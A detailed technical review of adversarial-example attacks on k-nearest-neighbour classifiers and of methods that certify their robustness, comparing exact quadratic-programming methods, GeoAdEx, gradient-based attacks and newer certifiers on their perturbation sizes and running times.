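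Finding the sides of a cell takes the most computation. Each side corresponds to one swap among the k nearest points, and the algorithm solves a program for each of the k(n − k) possible swaps to check whether it produces a side. Sitawarin and colleagues narrow down the swaps by proving that one can produce a side only if the incoming point is a neighbour of at least one of the current k points in the ordinary k = 1 Voronoi diagram. Two points are neighbours in that diagram if their cells touch.

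In high dimensions, finding those neighbours is also slow, so the faster version of GeoAdEx instead uses the m training points closest to each of the current k, with m = 20 in the main experiments. For k = 3, this gives at most 180 candidate sides per cell, compared with 5,991 for 2,000 training points.

With this substitution, the algorithm loses both of its guarantees. The 20 closest points may not include every true neighbour, so the search can miss a side and everything behind it. The first adversarial side removed from the queue might not be the nearest, and removing a side at distance 0.7 no longer proves that nothing closer exists. Leaving out borders also makes cells look too large, which can make the computed distances too short. Sitawarin and colleagues correct this for adversarial sides by recomputing their distances with all the borders included. This again gives a valid upper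 bound but no matching lower bound.

They used the faster version for k = 3, 5 and 7, with a limit of 100 seconds per input. GeoAdEx first runs Sitawarin and Wagner's 2020 gradient attack and discards sides further away than the distance that attack finds. It can also fall back on that distance if time runs out, which happened for 14 of 100 inputs on one small medical dataset.

For k = 1, the exact version is practical but slow. On a letter-recognition dataset with 15,000 training points, it took 7,450 seconds in total, compared with 78 seconds for the method from Wang and colleagues and 34,997 seconds for the region-based attack. All three give the same distances. Sitawarin and colleagues attribute the region-based attack's slowness to its general-purpose solver.

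### How far apart are the bounds?

Wang and colleagues also extend their lower bound to larger k. With k = 3 and two classes, changing the vote requires at least two other-class points among the three nearest. Each of them can have at most one own-class point ahead of it, so the attacker can ignore one border per point but must cross the rest. The distance required for each other-class point is therefore at least its second-largest border distance. Since the attacker needs two such points, the bound is the second smallest of these values. For any odd k, "second" becomes "(k + 1)/2-th" in both places. The calculation takes about as long for k = 9 as for k = 1.

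On the MNIST digits 0 and 8, the gap between this bound and QP-greedy's result widens steadily as k grows. All values are mean l2 distances.

| k | Lower bound | Upper bound (QP-greedy) | Upper bound exceeds lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.268 | 2.494 | 10% |
| 3 | 2.230 | 3.089 | 39% |
| 5 | 2.201 | 3.417 | 55% |
| 7 | 2.193 | 3.636 | 66% |
| 9 | 2.183 | 3.786 | 73% |

The two bounds are close enough to support most conclusions at k = 1, where the exact method could remove the remaining doubt, but they are too far apart to support many at k = 9.

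Both bounds probably contribute to the gap. The lower bound treats each other-class point separately. If one point requires a move to the left and another requires a move to the right, the formula counts both distances even though no single δ achieves both. This problem is likely to grow with the number of other-class points the attacker needs. For the upper bound, GeoAdEx found smaller mean changes than the attack from Wang and colleagues on all seven datasets where it was tried, at k = 3, 5 and 7. Those datasets do not include this pair of digits, but the results show that the changes found by the attack can be well above the minimum.

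### What an exact result can settle

The l∞ version of the exact method solves linear programs instead of quadratic ones. It gives an exact error of 27.06 per cent for 1-NN on MNIST when each pixel can change by at most 0.1. Attack and verification agree on that figure, so no future attack within the same limit can cause a higher error, which is rare in research on adversarial examples.

Wang and colleagues set this figure beside results for a small convolutional network.

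| Dataset | Model | Error on clean images | Error under attack | Error not ruled out by verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Network | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
| MNIST | 1-NN | 3.41% | 27.06% | 27.06% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Network | 9.36% | 81.85% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1-NN | 23.47% | 78.25% | 78.25% |

The network's figure is 100 per cent because the verification method could not prove any image safe, so the network's true error is between 81.68 and 100 per cent. On MNIST, 1-NN is clearly more robust than this network. But the network had no adversarial training, so the comparison does not show whether 1-NN would beat a network trained to resist these changes. On Fashion-MNIST, 1-NN has a small advantage under attack but more than twice the network's error on clean images. Wang and colleagues do not claim that 1-NN is the better model, and they expect it to be too inaccurate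 to compete on harder image sets.

Hagai and Weiss (2024) supply part of the missing comparison in *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier*. They tested 1-NN against TRADES, a strong form of adversarial training, on 135 two-class problems from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and the colour-image set CIFAR-10. On average, 1-NN was more accurate under attack. This result may not hold on the full ten-class datasets, because telling ten classes apart is much harder than telling two apart, especially for a method that compares raw pixels.

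### Newer certificates for k above 1

The more recent *Robustness verification of k-nearest neighbors by abstract interpretation* (Ranzato, 2024) addresses a slightly different question, whether the label can change anywhere within a given region around the input. It uses a technique from software verification to run kNN on ranges of feature values instead of single values, keeping every label that might result. If there is only one, the input is safe. The method is sound, meaning it never certifies an unsafe input as safe, but because it uses approximations, it may fail to certify a safe one.

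*Exact Robustness Certification of k-Nearest Neighbors* (Ranzato, Shakeel and Zanella, 2025) describes a certifier that divides the space into hypercubes and uses a graph of the order in which training points can come closest to the input. The certifier is complete as well as sound, so an input that fails the test has an adversarial example in the region tested. *Exact Robustness Certification of k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (Shakeel, 2025) reports that the certifier verified more than 90 per cent of samples on seven datasets. Such a percentage depends heavily on the size of the region, since almost any classifier would score well if the region were small enough.

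Even so, a complete certifier is useful for judging attacks. An evaluator can run an attack, with the same limit, on the inputs for which the certifier finds more than one label and count how many the attack misses. Repeating the certification with regions of different sizes would also narrow down the minimum distance for each input. Attacks for k above 1 could then be compared with these bounds, much as attacks for k = 1 can be compared with the exact distances from quadratic programming.

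Some certificates cover a different threat. *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN* (2023) certifies that a prediction would survive the removal of suspect training points, which has no bearing on altered test inputs. Rounding errors can also invalidate a certificate, because the proofs assume exact arithmetic. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) distinguishes the ideal certified radius from the one a program computes, which may be slightly too large for the guarantee to hold.

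### Why this doesn't carry over to network features

Most kNN defences search among the features of a neural network, and there the derivation breaks down at its first step. If φ is the function that turns an image into features, the constraint becomes

‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x_j)‖² ≤ ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x_i)‖².

The squared length of φ(x + δ) still cancels, so the constraint is linear in the features. But the attacker controls δ, and φ(x + δ) is not linear in δ. The set of successful changes is no longer a convex region with flat sides, so a polynomial-time solution is no longer guaranteed.

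An evaluator could still solve the quadratic program in feature space, treating φ(x) as the input, to find the distance from φ(x) to the nearest feature vector with a different label. This distance would not be an upper bound on the change needed in the image, because there may be no image that produces that feature vector. It would not be a lower bound either, because a network can turn a tiny change in pixels into a large change in features.

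*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) gives the condition under which a lower bound in feature space yields one in image space. If the network stretches distances from x by a factor of at most L, and the classifier's label stays the same for feature changes of up to ε, then it also stays the same for image changes of up to ε/L. For example, a feature radius of 2 and an L of 10 give an image radius of 0.2. The one-line proof works for any classifier on top of the network, including kNN.

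L is hard to find. Computing it exactly is NP-hard even for two-layer networks, and an overestimate makes the certified radius too small to be useful. Khan and colleagues train their network to keep L low by adding random noise to training images and penalising any pair whose features move too far apart. Random noise can miss the directions an attacker would choose, so they acknowledge that the true L will exceed the target and that their robustness figures are not certified. Their best MNIST model kept about 52.9 per cent accuracy under a standard gradient attack with an l∞ limit of 0.2.

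Voráček and Hein avoid the need for L by measuring the attacker's change in features as well. They apply the triangle-inequality bound directly to LPIPS, a distance computed from a fixed network's features that matches human judgements of similarity better than pixel distances do. According to Khan and colleagues, the resulting classifier reached a certified robust accuracy of 40.5 per cent on CIFAR-10. The certificate covers every image within a given LPIPS distance, but a very small pixel change could be enough to reach that distance, so it can't replace a bound in the l2 or l∞ norm, which are the norms normally used to report attacks on kNN defences.

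## How does the gradient-based kNN attack work?

Sitawarin and Wagner's attacks replace the kNN vote with a surrogate loss, a function of the distances between the input and the stored points. This loss has a usable gradient and falls as the input gets closer to being misclassified, so the attacker changes the image step by step to reduce it. The method is the same for raw pixels and for network features. A network's features are not linear in the image, but they and their distances to the stored points vary smoothly with it, which is enough for gradient descent.

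### The 2019 version

The attacker first chooses m training points, the guide samples, and then moves the input relative to them. In the simplest loss, each guide x_i contributes its squared distance from the altered input, multiplied by a weight w_i:

Σ w_i ‖x_i − (x + δ)‖².

The weight is 1 for a guide from the wrong class and −1 for a guide from the correct class, so reducing the loss moves the input toward the wrong class and away from the correct one. Sitawarin and Wagner rejected this version because it misrepresents the vote, in which only the k nearest training points count and their exact distances make no difference.

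They added a threshold η, which stands for the distance from the input to its k-th nearest neighbour. A guide closer than η gets a vote. An exact threshold would bring back the zero gradient, so they smoothed it with a sigmoid, the S-shaped curve

σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−4t)),

where t is the guide's distance minus η. The curve is close to 0 for guides well inside the threshold and close to 1 for guides well outside it. The l2 attack minimises

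Σ w_i σ(‖x_i − (x + δ)‖ − η) + c‖δ‖².

The last term penalises large changes, and c sets the weight of the penalty. The l∞ version has no penalty and writes each pixel as a rescaled tanh function, which keeps its value within the permitted range.

The attacker finds the wrong class whose average is closest to the input and uses the m members of that class closest to the input as guides. All the weights are then 1. The threshold is the distance from a training point to its k-th nearest neighbour, averaged over the whole training set. The attacker computes the guides and the threshold once and keeps them for all 400 steps, which avoids a slow neighbour search at every step.

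As the input moves, its distance to its k-th neighbour changes, so the old threshold no longer shows which training points get a vote. The input may also approach training points of the correct class that were not near it at the start, and the loss does not include them because every guide comes from the wrong class.

In the two-point example, with A at (0, 0), B at (2, 0) and the input at (0, 4), the only guide available is the class B point. The shortest way to get closer to that point is to move straight towards it, so the loss is always smallest somewhere on that line. The 2019 attack therefore searches for the same adversarial example as the straight-line attack, at a distance of 2.24 from the input, although the true minimum is 1.

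The sigmoid causes another problem on raw pixels. A guide 3 units beyond the threshold has a gradient about 40,000 times weaker than a guide at the threshold, so it hardly moves the input. Sitawarin and Wagner designed the loss for Deep kNN, which uses cosine distance. This is equivalent to scaling every feature vector to length 1, so two vectors are never more than 2 apart. MNIST images can be much farther apart.

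### The 2020 objective

Sitawarin and Wagner replaced the sigmoid in 2020 and now look for the δ that minimises

Σ max{ w_i (‖x_i − (x + δ)‖² − η²) + Δ, 0 } + c‖δ‖²,

where the sum runs over the m guides. As before, x is the original input, δ is the change, η is the threshold, and w_i is 1 for wrong-class guides and −1 for correct-class ones. Δ is a small positive constant, such as 0.00001. The function max{·, 0} returns its argument if that is positive and zero otherwise. Neural networks use the same function under the name ReLU.

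The printed signs agree with the attack's aim, though they are easy to get wrong when reimplementing it. For a wrong-class guide, the term is positive while the guide is outside the threshold, so the attacker reduces the loss by moving closer to it. The term falls to zero once the guide is just inside, and moving closer doesn't reduce it further. For a correct-class guide, the weight of −1 reverses the comparison, so the term is positive while the guide is inside the threshold and falls to zero once it is just outside.

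In the example with the input at (0, 4), the nearest neighbour is the class A point, so η is 4. The squared distances to A and B are 16 and 20, and both terms are positive (A's only by Δ). The gradient step combines a move towards B, in the direction (2, −4), with a move away from A, in the direction (0, 4). The vertical parts cancel, so the input moves right, at right angles to the border. If c is small enough, the loss is smallest at about (1, 3.87), a move of 1.01, compared with 2.24 for the 2019 version.

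The point (1, 3.87) is equally far from A and B, so without Δ the attack could end in a tie. Δ forces the input slightly over the border.

Unlike the sigmoid, the new loss does not flatten out for distant guides. A guide pulls harder the farther away it is, and stops pulling once it is inside the threshold. The new loss also avoids exponentials, which can overflow or underflow.

The new loss still doesn't match the vote exactly. Suppose k is 3 and the attacker uses the two nearest correct-class points as guides. If both are outside the threshold, so is every other correct-class point, and all three neighbours belong to wrong classes. But two neighbours from the same wrong class are enough to change the label. The loss can therefore stay positive where the classifier is already wrong, and an attacker who waits for it to reach zero will change the input more than necessary.

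### The steps of the attack

The complete attack runs this search several times:

1. Start at the input itself or at a nearby training point from another class, and add a little random noise.
2. Take gradient steps on the loss. Every p steps, recompute η and choose new guides.
3. Classify the altered input at regular intervals. Save it if it is misclassified and closer to the original than any earlier success.
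4. Adjust c by binary search and repeat steps 2 and 3.
5. Repeat everything from the next starting point, then return the closest success.

Recomputing η corrects the out-of-date threshold. In a toy case with k = 1, a circle is at 0, a triangle at 4 and the input at 1, all on one line. The initial threshold is 1, so the triangle only counts as a neighbour once the input reaches 3, although the label changes at 2. Recomputing the threshold when the input is at 1.9 raises it to 1.9, so the triangle counts from 2.1 onwards. Updating at every step would be best but slow. Sitawarin and Wagner recommend a p of roughly 10 to 100 and used 20 in their tests on plain kNN, where the updates and repeated starts raised the running time from about one minute to five.

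Half of the guides are now the nearest training points of the correct class. The other half come from a single wrong class, the one whose m/2 closest members have the smallest total distance. Including correct-class guides makes the attack account for the points it must move the input away from, and updating them adds correct-class points that the input meets on the way. The printed formula for choosing guides measures distance from the original input x, which would give the same guides at every update, so it should presumably use the altered input.

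The extra starting points help because a run from the original image may get stuck. On network features, small steps may lead to a local minimum of the loss where the model still classifies the image correctly. A run that starts at a training point the model already assigns to another class begins with a misclassified input, and the penalty on δ then pulls it towards the original image. Sitawarin and Wagner used three such points. Their text describes q runs for q points, but their pseudocode adds a run from the original image, making q + 1.

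With k = 5, three wrong-class neighbours win the vote, so the smallest sensible number of guides, m, is 6, with three from each side. More guides can help a run get past a bad position, but reducing the loss to zero then requires more wrong-class neighbours than the vote does. The attack can therefore begin with a larger m and reduce it after each success until it reaches k, or k + 1 if k is odd. Sitawarin and Wagner write that at this final m, the attack must have succeeded if the guide terms reach zero. For odd k that is right as long as the threshold is up to date, because the wrong-class guides then fill a majority of the k places.

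The binary search on c balances the attack's success against the size of the perturbation. In the toy case with the threshold fixed at 1, setting c to 1 moves the input by 1.5, to 2.5. With c at 1.9 it moves only 1.03, and with c at 2.1 it stops just short of the border and the attack fails. A search between these values gets close to the true minimum move of 1, even with the old threshold. The 2019 attack also had this search, but it did not save the smallest successful perturbation throughout each run. The new attack does, so it records adversarial examples that the 2019 attack passed over.

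An evaluator reproducing the 2019 attack as a comparison should work from the 2019 paper. The 2020 paper describes its threshold as the distance from x to its own k-th neighbour, and it squares the distances inside the sigmoid, which makes the curve flatten much sooner.

### Attacking network features

For Deep kNN, the attacker adds up the guide terms over all the layers that the defence searches:

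Σ_l Σ_i max{ w_i (d_l(x_i, x + δ)² − η_l²) + Δ, 0 } + c‖δ‖².

Here d_l is the distance between two images' features at layer l, and each layer has its own threshold η_l. The attacker uses backpropagation, the usual method for computing gradients in networks, to find how changes to the pixels affect these distances. The penalty still applies to the change in pixels, and the attacker tests the complete defence on an actual altered image. The size of a successful change is therefore an upper bound on the minimum adversarial distance.

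Papernot and McDaniel had tested Deep kNN with an adaptive attack that used a single guide, the nearest training image from a wrong class. The attack tried to make the input's first-layer features match the guide's, on the assumption that the later layers would then match too. Sitawarin and Wagner considered this too strict, because the attacker needs only enough wrong-class neighbours to win the vote and does not have to match any particular image. Because the votes are added up across layers, the attacker can also lose in some layers and still succeed. In their example, successfully attacked images still had mostly correct-class neighbours in the first layer, but nearly all their neighbours in the last layer were from the wrong class.

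To save time, the attacker chooses guides by their distance in the first layer and uses the same guides for all later layers. Guides that are close in the first layer may be poor targets in the last, so an evaluator with enough computing power could try choosing guides separately for each layer.

The loss for the single-layer defence is the same, with only the network's penultimate layer in the sum. For the defence by Dubey and colleagues, the attacker measures distance in the reduced space where that defence searches:

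d(x₁, x₂) = ‖A(φ(x₁) − μ) − A(φ(x₂) − μ)‖.

The vector φ(x) joins the pooled features from the layers in use, μ is its average over the training set, and the matrix A reduces its dimension by principal component analysis (PCA), a linear method. The average μ cancels out. This defence averages predictions instead of counting labels, so the loss is a less direct substitute here. How well it works depends on how closely the network's predictions for the guides match their labels.

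Deep kNN also reports a credibility score, and a defender may reject inputs that score low. An attacker can respond by saving an image only if it is misclassified and a large enough share of its neighbours belong to the wrong class. The loss stays the same, but the resulting changes to the image are larger.

### Learning to imitate the neighbours

In AdvKNN, the attack by Li and colleagues, the attacker trains a small network to predict the mix of labels among an image's k nearest neighbours. This small network, a single fully connected layer in their experiments, takes features from one layer of the defended network. The attacker can therefore compute gradients through both networks and use any ordinary gradient-based attack, without guide samples.

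If 60 of an image's 75 neighbours are sevens and 15 are nines, the block should output 0.8 for "7" and 0.2 for "9". Training on the winning label alone would push the first figure towards 1 and lose the information about how close the vote was. Li and colleagues therefore combine two losses. With p for the true mix, q for the block's output and t for the label that kNN predicts, they minimise

0.3 × (−log q_t) + Σ p_i (log p_i − log q_i),

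added up over the training images. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

They combined the block with the fast gradient sign method and with the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats smaller steps of the same kind. The table gives Deep kNN's percentage accuracy under BIM. SVHN is a set of house-number photographs.

| Dataset | No attack | BIM on the network alone | With the block | With the block and the distribution loss |
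|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.89 | 16.80 | 6.49 | 5.97 |
| SVHN | 90.35 | 17.90 | 13.98 | 10.23 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.28 | 16.28 | 14.87 | 12.88 |

BIM on the network alone, with no adjustment for kNN, causes most of the drop in accuracy. An image that fools the network usually has features like those of the wrong class, so its neighbours change as well. Together, the block and the distribution loss lower accuracy by a further 3 to 11 percentage points, but they did not always help against kNN on a single layer. On Fashion-MNIST, for example, accuracy was 5.82 per cent under BIM alone and 7.54 per cent under the full method.

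Li and colleagues emphasise a comparison on MNIST between their attack, AdvKNN, and the 2019 attack. AdvKNN reduced Deep kNN's accuracy to below 6 per cent with a mean l2 distance of 1.49, while the 2019 attack left accuracy at 17.44 per cent with a mean distance of 3.476. But they used the l∞ version of the 2019 attack, which isn't designed to keep the l2 distance small. The l2 version had fooled Deep kNN on every image, with a mean distance of 2.164. AdvKNN may still be the better attack, but the gap is much smaller than this comparison suggests.

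The block's accuracy on unaltered images was within 0.7 points of the accuracy of the kNN it imitates. This doesn't show how well it predicts the neighbours of altered images, which is what the attacker needs it to do. The 2020 attack has an advantage here because it keeps looking up the real neighbours as the image changes.

### A loss that compares every class

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *ASK*, return to guide samples but take K of them from every class. For each class, they average the distances from the altered input to its K guides, divide by a constant τ (the temperature), and compute S = exp(−average/τ). The attacker then maximises

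−log( S_correct / sum of S over all classes ).

The loss rises as the input moves away from the correct class relative to the others. The attacker doesn't have to choose one wrong class in advance, and the loss has no threshold to update. However, the guides are the training points nearest to the original input, so they may no longer be the nearest once the input has moved, as in the 2019 attack.

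The tests used Deep kNN on an adversarially trained network for CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. When the defence searched only the network's third convolutional block, ASK reduced accuracy to 35.1 per cent, compared with 58.9 per cent for AdvKNN and 60.7 per cent for an earlier Deep kNN attack, apparently Sitawarin and Wagner's from 2019. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, ASK's lead over the stronger of the other two attacks was at least 16 points with changes of up to 8, but only 3 to 11 points with changes of up to 4. If the earlier attack is the 2019 one, these results do not show whether ASK beats the 2020 successor to that attack.

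The choice of layer mattered a lot in the same experiments. When the defence searched the fourth block, attacking that block left 36.7 per cent accuracy, while attacking the third block left 55.2 per cent. Attacking both blocks together left 37.1 per cent, so an attacker who is unsure of the layer loses little by including several. The temperature mattered less. When Wang, Chen and colleagues raised it to as much as 1,000 times its best value, ASK became weaker but still did better than the two older attacks.

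### Limits of the gradient attack

None of these attacks gives a lower bound on the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation, so they cannot confirm that a perturbation is optimal. The quadratic programs of Wang and colleagues do find the exact minimum for 1-NN. Wang and colleagues also wrote in 2019 that continuous approximations "clearly" cannot find the optimal perturbation, which is too strong as a general rule because the substitute attack finds it in the two-point example.

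The 2020 paper covers only l2 changes. To test a claim about l∞, an evaluator would have to adapt the paper's loss or use one of the other attacks, which all have l∞ versions.

Even on raw pixels, a run can end in a local minimum, because the terms that push the input away from correct-class guides make the loss non-convex. A longer search may not help. When Sitawarin and colleagues gave the 2020 attack more computing time on three small datasets, the adversarial examples it found were typically little or no closer to the original inputs, while their own geometric search kept finding closer ones.

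The attack can also pick a poor target class, since the wrong class with the closest guides is not always the easiest to reach. Sitawarin and Wagner describe a stronger version that runs the attack once for each wrong class and keeps the smallest successful perturbation. On MNIST this takes nine times as long.

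## Which kNN attack finds the smallest perturbation, and at what cost?

For plain kNN with k above 1, Sitawarin and Wagner's 2020 gradient attack found smaller perturbations than attacks based on quadratic programs in two published comparisons. GeoAdEx, which searches outward through Voronoi cells, finds even smaller ones on some small datasets, given enough time. For k = 1, an exact method computes the true minimum in seconds, so an evaluator needs neither the gradient attack nor GeoAdEx.

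### The 2020 comparison on MNIST

Sitawarin and Wagner built kNN classifiers to distinguish the MNIST digits 3 and 5, using 1,000 training images of each. They kept all 784 pixels, whereas Yang and colleagues reduced the images to 25 dimensions for the same task. The means below cover 200 test images, including any that the classifier got wrong before the attack. The running times are totals for 100 images.

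| k | Attack | Mean l2 distance | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Region-based, exact | 2.4753 | 30 hours |
| 1 | Region-based, approximate | 2.4753 | 2 hours |
| 1 | Gradient, 2019 | 3.4337 | 1 minute |
| 1 | Gradient, 2020 | 2.7475 | 5 minutes |
| 3 | Region-based, approximate | 2.9857 | 11 hours |
| 3 | Gradient, 2019 | 3.9132 | 1 minute |
| 3 | Gradient, 2020 | 2.9671 | 5 minutes |
| 5 | Region-based, approximate | 3.2473 | 44 hours |
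| 5 | Gradient, 2019 | 3.9757 | 1 minute |
| 5 | Gradient, 2020 | 3.0913 | 5 minutes |

At k = 1, the 2020 attack's mean perturbation is 11 per cent above the true minimum, compared with 39 per cent for the 2019 attack, so the redesign removed about 70 per cent of the excess. At k = 3 and k = 5 the true minimum is unknown because the exact search is too slow. The 2020 attack's mean perturbation was smaller than that of the approximate region-based attack by 0.6 per cent at k = 3 and 4.8 per cent at k = 5. The paper gives no confidence intervals, and a difference of 0.6 per cent on 200 images is too small to rank the two attacks.

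The running times differ much more. The region-based attack searched 50 cells at every k but took 22 times as long at k = 5 as at k = 1, because the quadratic program for each cell had up to five times as many constraints. The gradient attack's guide samples only increased from two to six, and its running time stayed at about five minutes.

Part of the speed gap comes from equipment and code. The gradient attack can run on a graphics card, which the test machine had. The region-based code cannot, and it relies on a general-purpose commercial solver. The exact result at k = 1 took 30 hours, or 18 minutes per image, while Wang and colleagues' solver needed about two seconds per image on the full MNIST training set, which is 30 times larger. That solver was also the fastest exact method on all seven datasets in the later GeoAdEx tests. On two Fashion-MNIST classes with 12,000 training points,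 it took 333 seconds, compared with 18,461 for the region-based attack. At k = 1, therefore, the gradient attack has no real speed advantage to offset its 11 per cent error.

### GeoAdEx on seven datasets

Sitawarin and colleagues presented GeoAdEx at NeurIPS in 2021. They compared it with the 2020 gradient attack, the approximate region-based attack and Wang and colleagues' QP-greedy attack. The seven datasets are mostly small tables of records, with 490 to 15,000 training points and 2 to 54 features. On each dataset, the researchers attacked 100 random test points and repeated the experiment with ten random splits into training and test data.

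GeoAdEx had the smallest mean distance on all seven datasets at k = 3 and k = 5, and on four of them at k = 7. On average, its mean distance was 11, 8 and 4 per cent below that of the best other attack at k = 3, 5 and 7 respectively. The best other attack was the gradient attack every time, followed by QP-greedy and then the region-based attack. The 2020 comparison on MNIST had therefore tested the gradient attack against the region-based attack, which turned out to be the weakest of these.

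These three results, with 95 per cent confidence intervals, show how much the margin varies.

| Dataset | k | GeoAdEx | Gradient, 2020 | QP-greedy | Region-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 3 | 0.0786 ± 0.0042 | 0.1055 ± 0.0068 | 0.1164 ± 0.0052 | 0.1392 ± 0.0077 |
| Fashion-MNIST, two classes | 3 | 0.1509 ± 0.0076 | 0.1554 ± 0.0121 | 0.1643 ± 0.0047 | 0.1773 ± 0.0043 |
| Letters | 7 | 0.1151 ± 0.0065 | 0.1127 ± 0.0049 | 0.1395 ± 0.0034 | 0.1637 ± 0.0035 |

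On Diabetes, GeoAdEx finds clearly smaller perturbations than the gradient attack, whose mean is 34 per cent higher. GeoAdEx gives only an upper bound on the true minimum, so the gradient attack may overstate that minimum by more than 34 per cent. On the other two datasets in the table, the difference between the two attacks lies within the intervals.

The intervals of these two attacks are separate in only six of the 21 combinations of dataset and k: Diabetes and Covtype at k = 3 and k = 5, Australian at k = 3, and Gaussian at k = 5. At k = 7 they overlap on every dataset, so the score of four wins to three is weak evidence about which attack is better there. Attacks with overlapping intervals may still differ, and an image-by-image comparison could detect smaller differences, but the paper does not report one.

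At k = 7, GeoAdEx loses to the gradient attack three times, by 0.5 to 2 per cent. This is odd because GeoAdEx starts from a distance found by the gradient attack and can only improve on it. The starting run probably used lighter settings than the gradient attack run reported in the comparison. The running times on Covtype fit this explanation, since GeoAdEx took 727 seconds including its starting run, while the gradient attack alone took 1,225. An evaluator can avoid such losses by starting GeoAdEx from the shortest distance that any attack has already found.

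### Why overlap between classes matters

With k above 1, the approximate region-based attack can miss the nearest adversarial cell because it checks only cells that contain a training point of another class. Suppose k = 3 and five training points lie on a line, with class A at 0, 2 and 6 and class B at 1 and 5. Between 2.5 and 3.5, the three nearest points are those at 1, 2 and 5, so the label is B. Everywhere else the label is A, even at the two class B points. An input at 2.2 needs to move only 0.3 to be misclassified, but the region-based attack fails because it checks only the cells around 1 and 5, which both have the label A. GeoAdEx succeeds because the first border it crosses is the one at 2.5.

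Small cells with alternating labels are common where classes mix. Sitawarin and colleagues tested the effect of mixing at k = 5, using two classes of points drawn from 20-dimensional normal distributions with variance 1. They reduced the distance between the centres from 3 units to 0.6, which lowered the best possible classifier's accuracy from about 93 per cent to about 62 per cent. GeoAdEx's lead over all three rivals was larger when the classes were closer together.

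The main comparison included a version of this dataset, called Gaussian, with the centres 1 unit apart. The region-based attack's mean distance there rose from 0.1138 at k = 3 to 0.2204 at k = 7, while GeoAdEx's barely changed, from 0.0426 to 0.0425. At k = 7, the region-based attack therefore overestimated the smallest perturbation at least fivefold on average. An evaluator who used only that attack would wrongly conclude that the larger k nearly doubles the classifier's robustness.

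For the real datasets, Sitawarin and colleagues measured how close the classes are by using samples to estimate the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each class and the class nearest to it. GeoAdEx led QP-greedy and the region-based attack most clearly on data with close classes, such as Diabetes. Class overlap explains less of its lead over the gradient attack, which was only 4 per cent at k = 3 on the Gaussian data, where the classes overlap heavily. The three datasets where GeoAdEx clearly beat the gradient attack at k = 3 have at most 2,000 training points, so dataset size may also matter.

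A larger k also gives GeoAdEx more candidate sides to consider per cell, up to 180 at k = 3 and up to 980 at k = 7 with its default settings. It will therefore usually get through fewer cells within the same limit of 100 seconds per input, which may be why its advantage shrinks.

### What extra time buys

The appendix to the GeoAdEx paper lists these running times, in seconds.

| Dataset | Training points | GeoAdEx | Gradient, 2020 | QP-greedy | Region-based |
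|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 490 | 3,351 | 654 | 361 | 8 |
| Covtype | 2,000 | 727 | 1,225 | 363 | 925 |
| Diabetes | 568 | 1,987 | 465 | 128 | 9 |
| Fourclass | 662 | 1,424 | 336 | 129 | 7 |
| Gaussian | 10,000 | 2,525 | 811 | 226 | 599 |
| Letters | 15,000 | 4,030 | 3,372 | 259 | 1,555 |
| Fashion-MNIST, two classes | 12,000 | 6,427 | 972 | 272 | 2,151 |

The running times in the appendix are identical for k = 3, 5 and 7, which can hardly be right. The paper also describes the gradient attack as always the fastest, but in the table it is slower than QP-greedy on every dataset and slower than the region-based attack on six of the seven. This ranking is nearly the reverse of the 2020 result. The later tests used no graphics card, the data had far fewer dimensions than MNIST, and the region-based code ran in parallel while the other programs did not. Running times from either paper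 are therefore a poor guide to speed on other data and hardware.

A fairer comparison gives each attack increasing amounts of time and records how far its distances fall, as Sitawarin and colleagues did on the Australian, Covtype and Diabetes datasets. With about one second per input, at least one other attack was faster and more accurate than GeoAdEx on Australian and Diabetes. With longer runs, GeoAdEx's mean distance was 10 per cent lower than the second-best attack's on Australian, 15 per cent lower on Covtype and 20 per cent lower on Diabetes.

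GeoAdEx benefits from extra time because it searches the cells in order of distance, so a longer search covers a larger area around the input. QP-greedy and the region-based attack also try more candidates with extra time, but not in order of distance, and the region-based attack runs out of candidates once it has checked every training point of another class. The gradient attack tends to settle in the same local minimum however many steps it takes. In the experiment, its extra time went only to more steps, a longer binary search, and more frequent updates and checks. No starting points were added, so the gradient attack may be able to improve more than these curves show.

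GeoAdEx has its own setting, m, which is the number of nearby training points it considers for each of a cell's k points. Unlike a longer time limit, a larger m can cause more inputs to run out of time. On Diabetes, raising m from 5 to 20 cut the number of inputs that ran out of time from 41 in 100 to 14, because the search missed fewer nearby cells. Raising it to 120 brought the number back up to 17, because each cell took longer to process.

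Running the gradient attack first also saves time. Without this step, GeoAdEx took about twice as long on Covtype and four times as long on Fourclass, where the number of inputs on which it timed out rose from 4 to 43. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest spending 10 to 20 per cent of the total time on the gradient attack.

### Exact answers for larger k

No algorithm is likely to eliminate the trade-off between accuracy and time. In *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025) study "counterfactual explanations". A counterfactual explanation is the closest input that would have received a different label, which for a correctly classified input is the minimum adversarial example. They show that an algorithm can find it for Euclidean distance in time n^O(k), where n measures the size of the problem, and prove that the exponential dependence on k is unavoidable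 under widely believed assumptions. This is a worst-case result, so particular datasets may still be easy.

In *Optimal counterfactual explanations for k-Nearest Neighbors using Mathematical Optimization and Constraint Programming*, Contardo, Fukasawa and colleagues (2023) tested k from 5 to 35 with up to 4,000 training points. They measured distance in the l1 norm, so their results are not comparable with the l2 distances above. Their best method reduced the average solution time from 780 to 451 seconds, counting runs that hit the one-hour limit as 3,600 seconds. This method rounds the inputs to a grid, which can exclude some solutions.

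Much of the saving comes from discarding training points that are too far away to matter. Suppose a solver already has an adversarial example at distance 1, so it only needs to search positions within 1 of the input. If every such position has at least k training points within 3, then a training point more than 4 from the input can't be among the k nearest to any of them, and the solver can ignore it. This argument relies only on the triangle inequality, so it would also work for Euclidean distance. The gradient attack could supply the first adversarial example.

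### Attacks since 2021

A literature search up to October 2026 found no newer attack that beats GeoAdEx or the 2020 gradient attack on plain kNN, but the search was too limited to rule one out.

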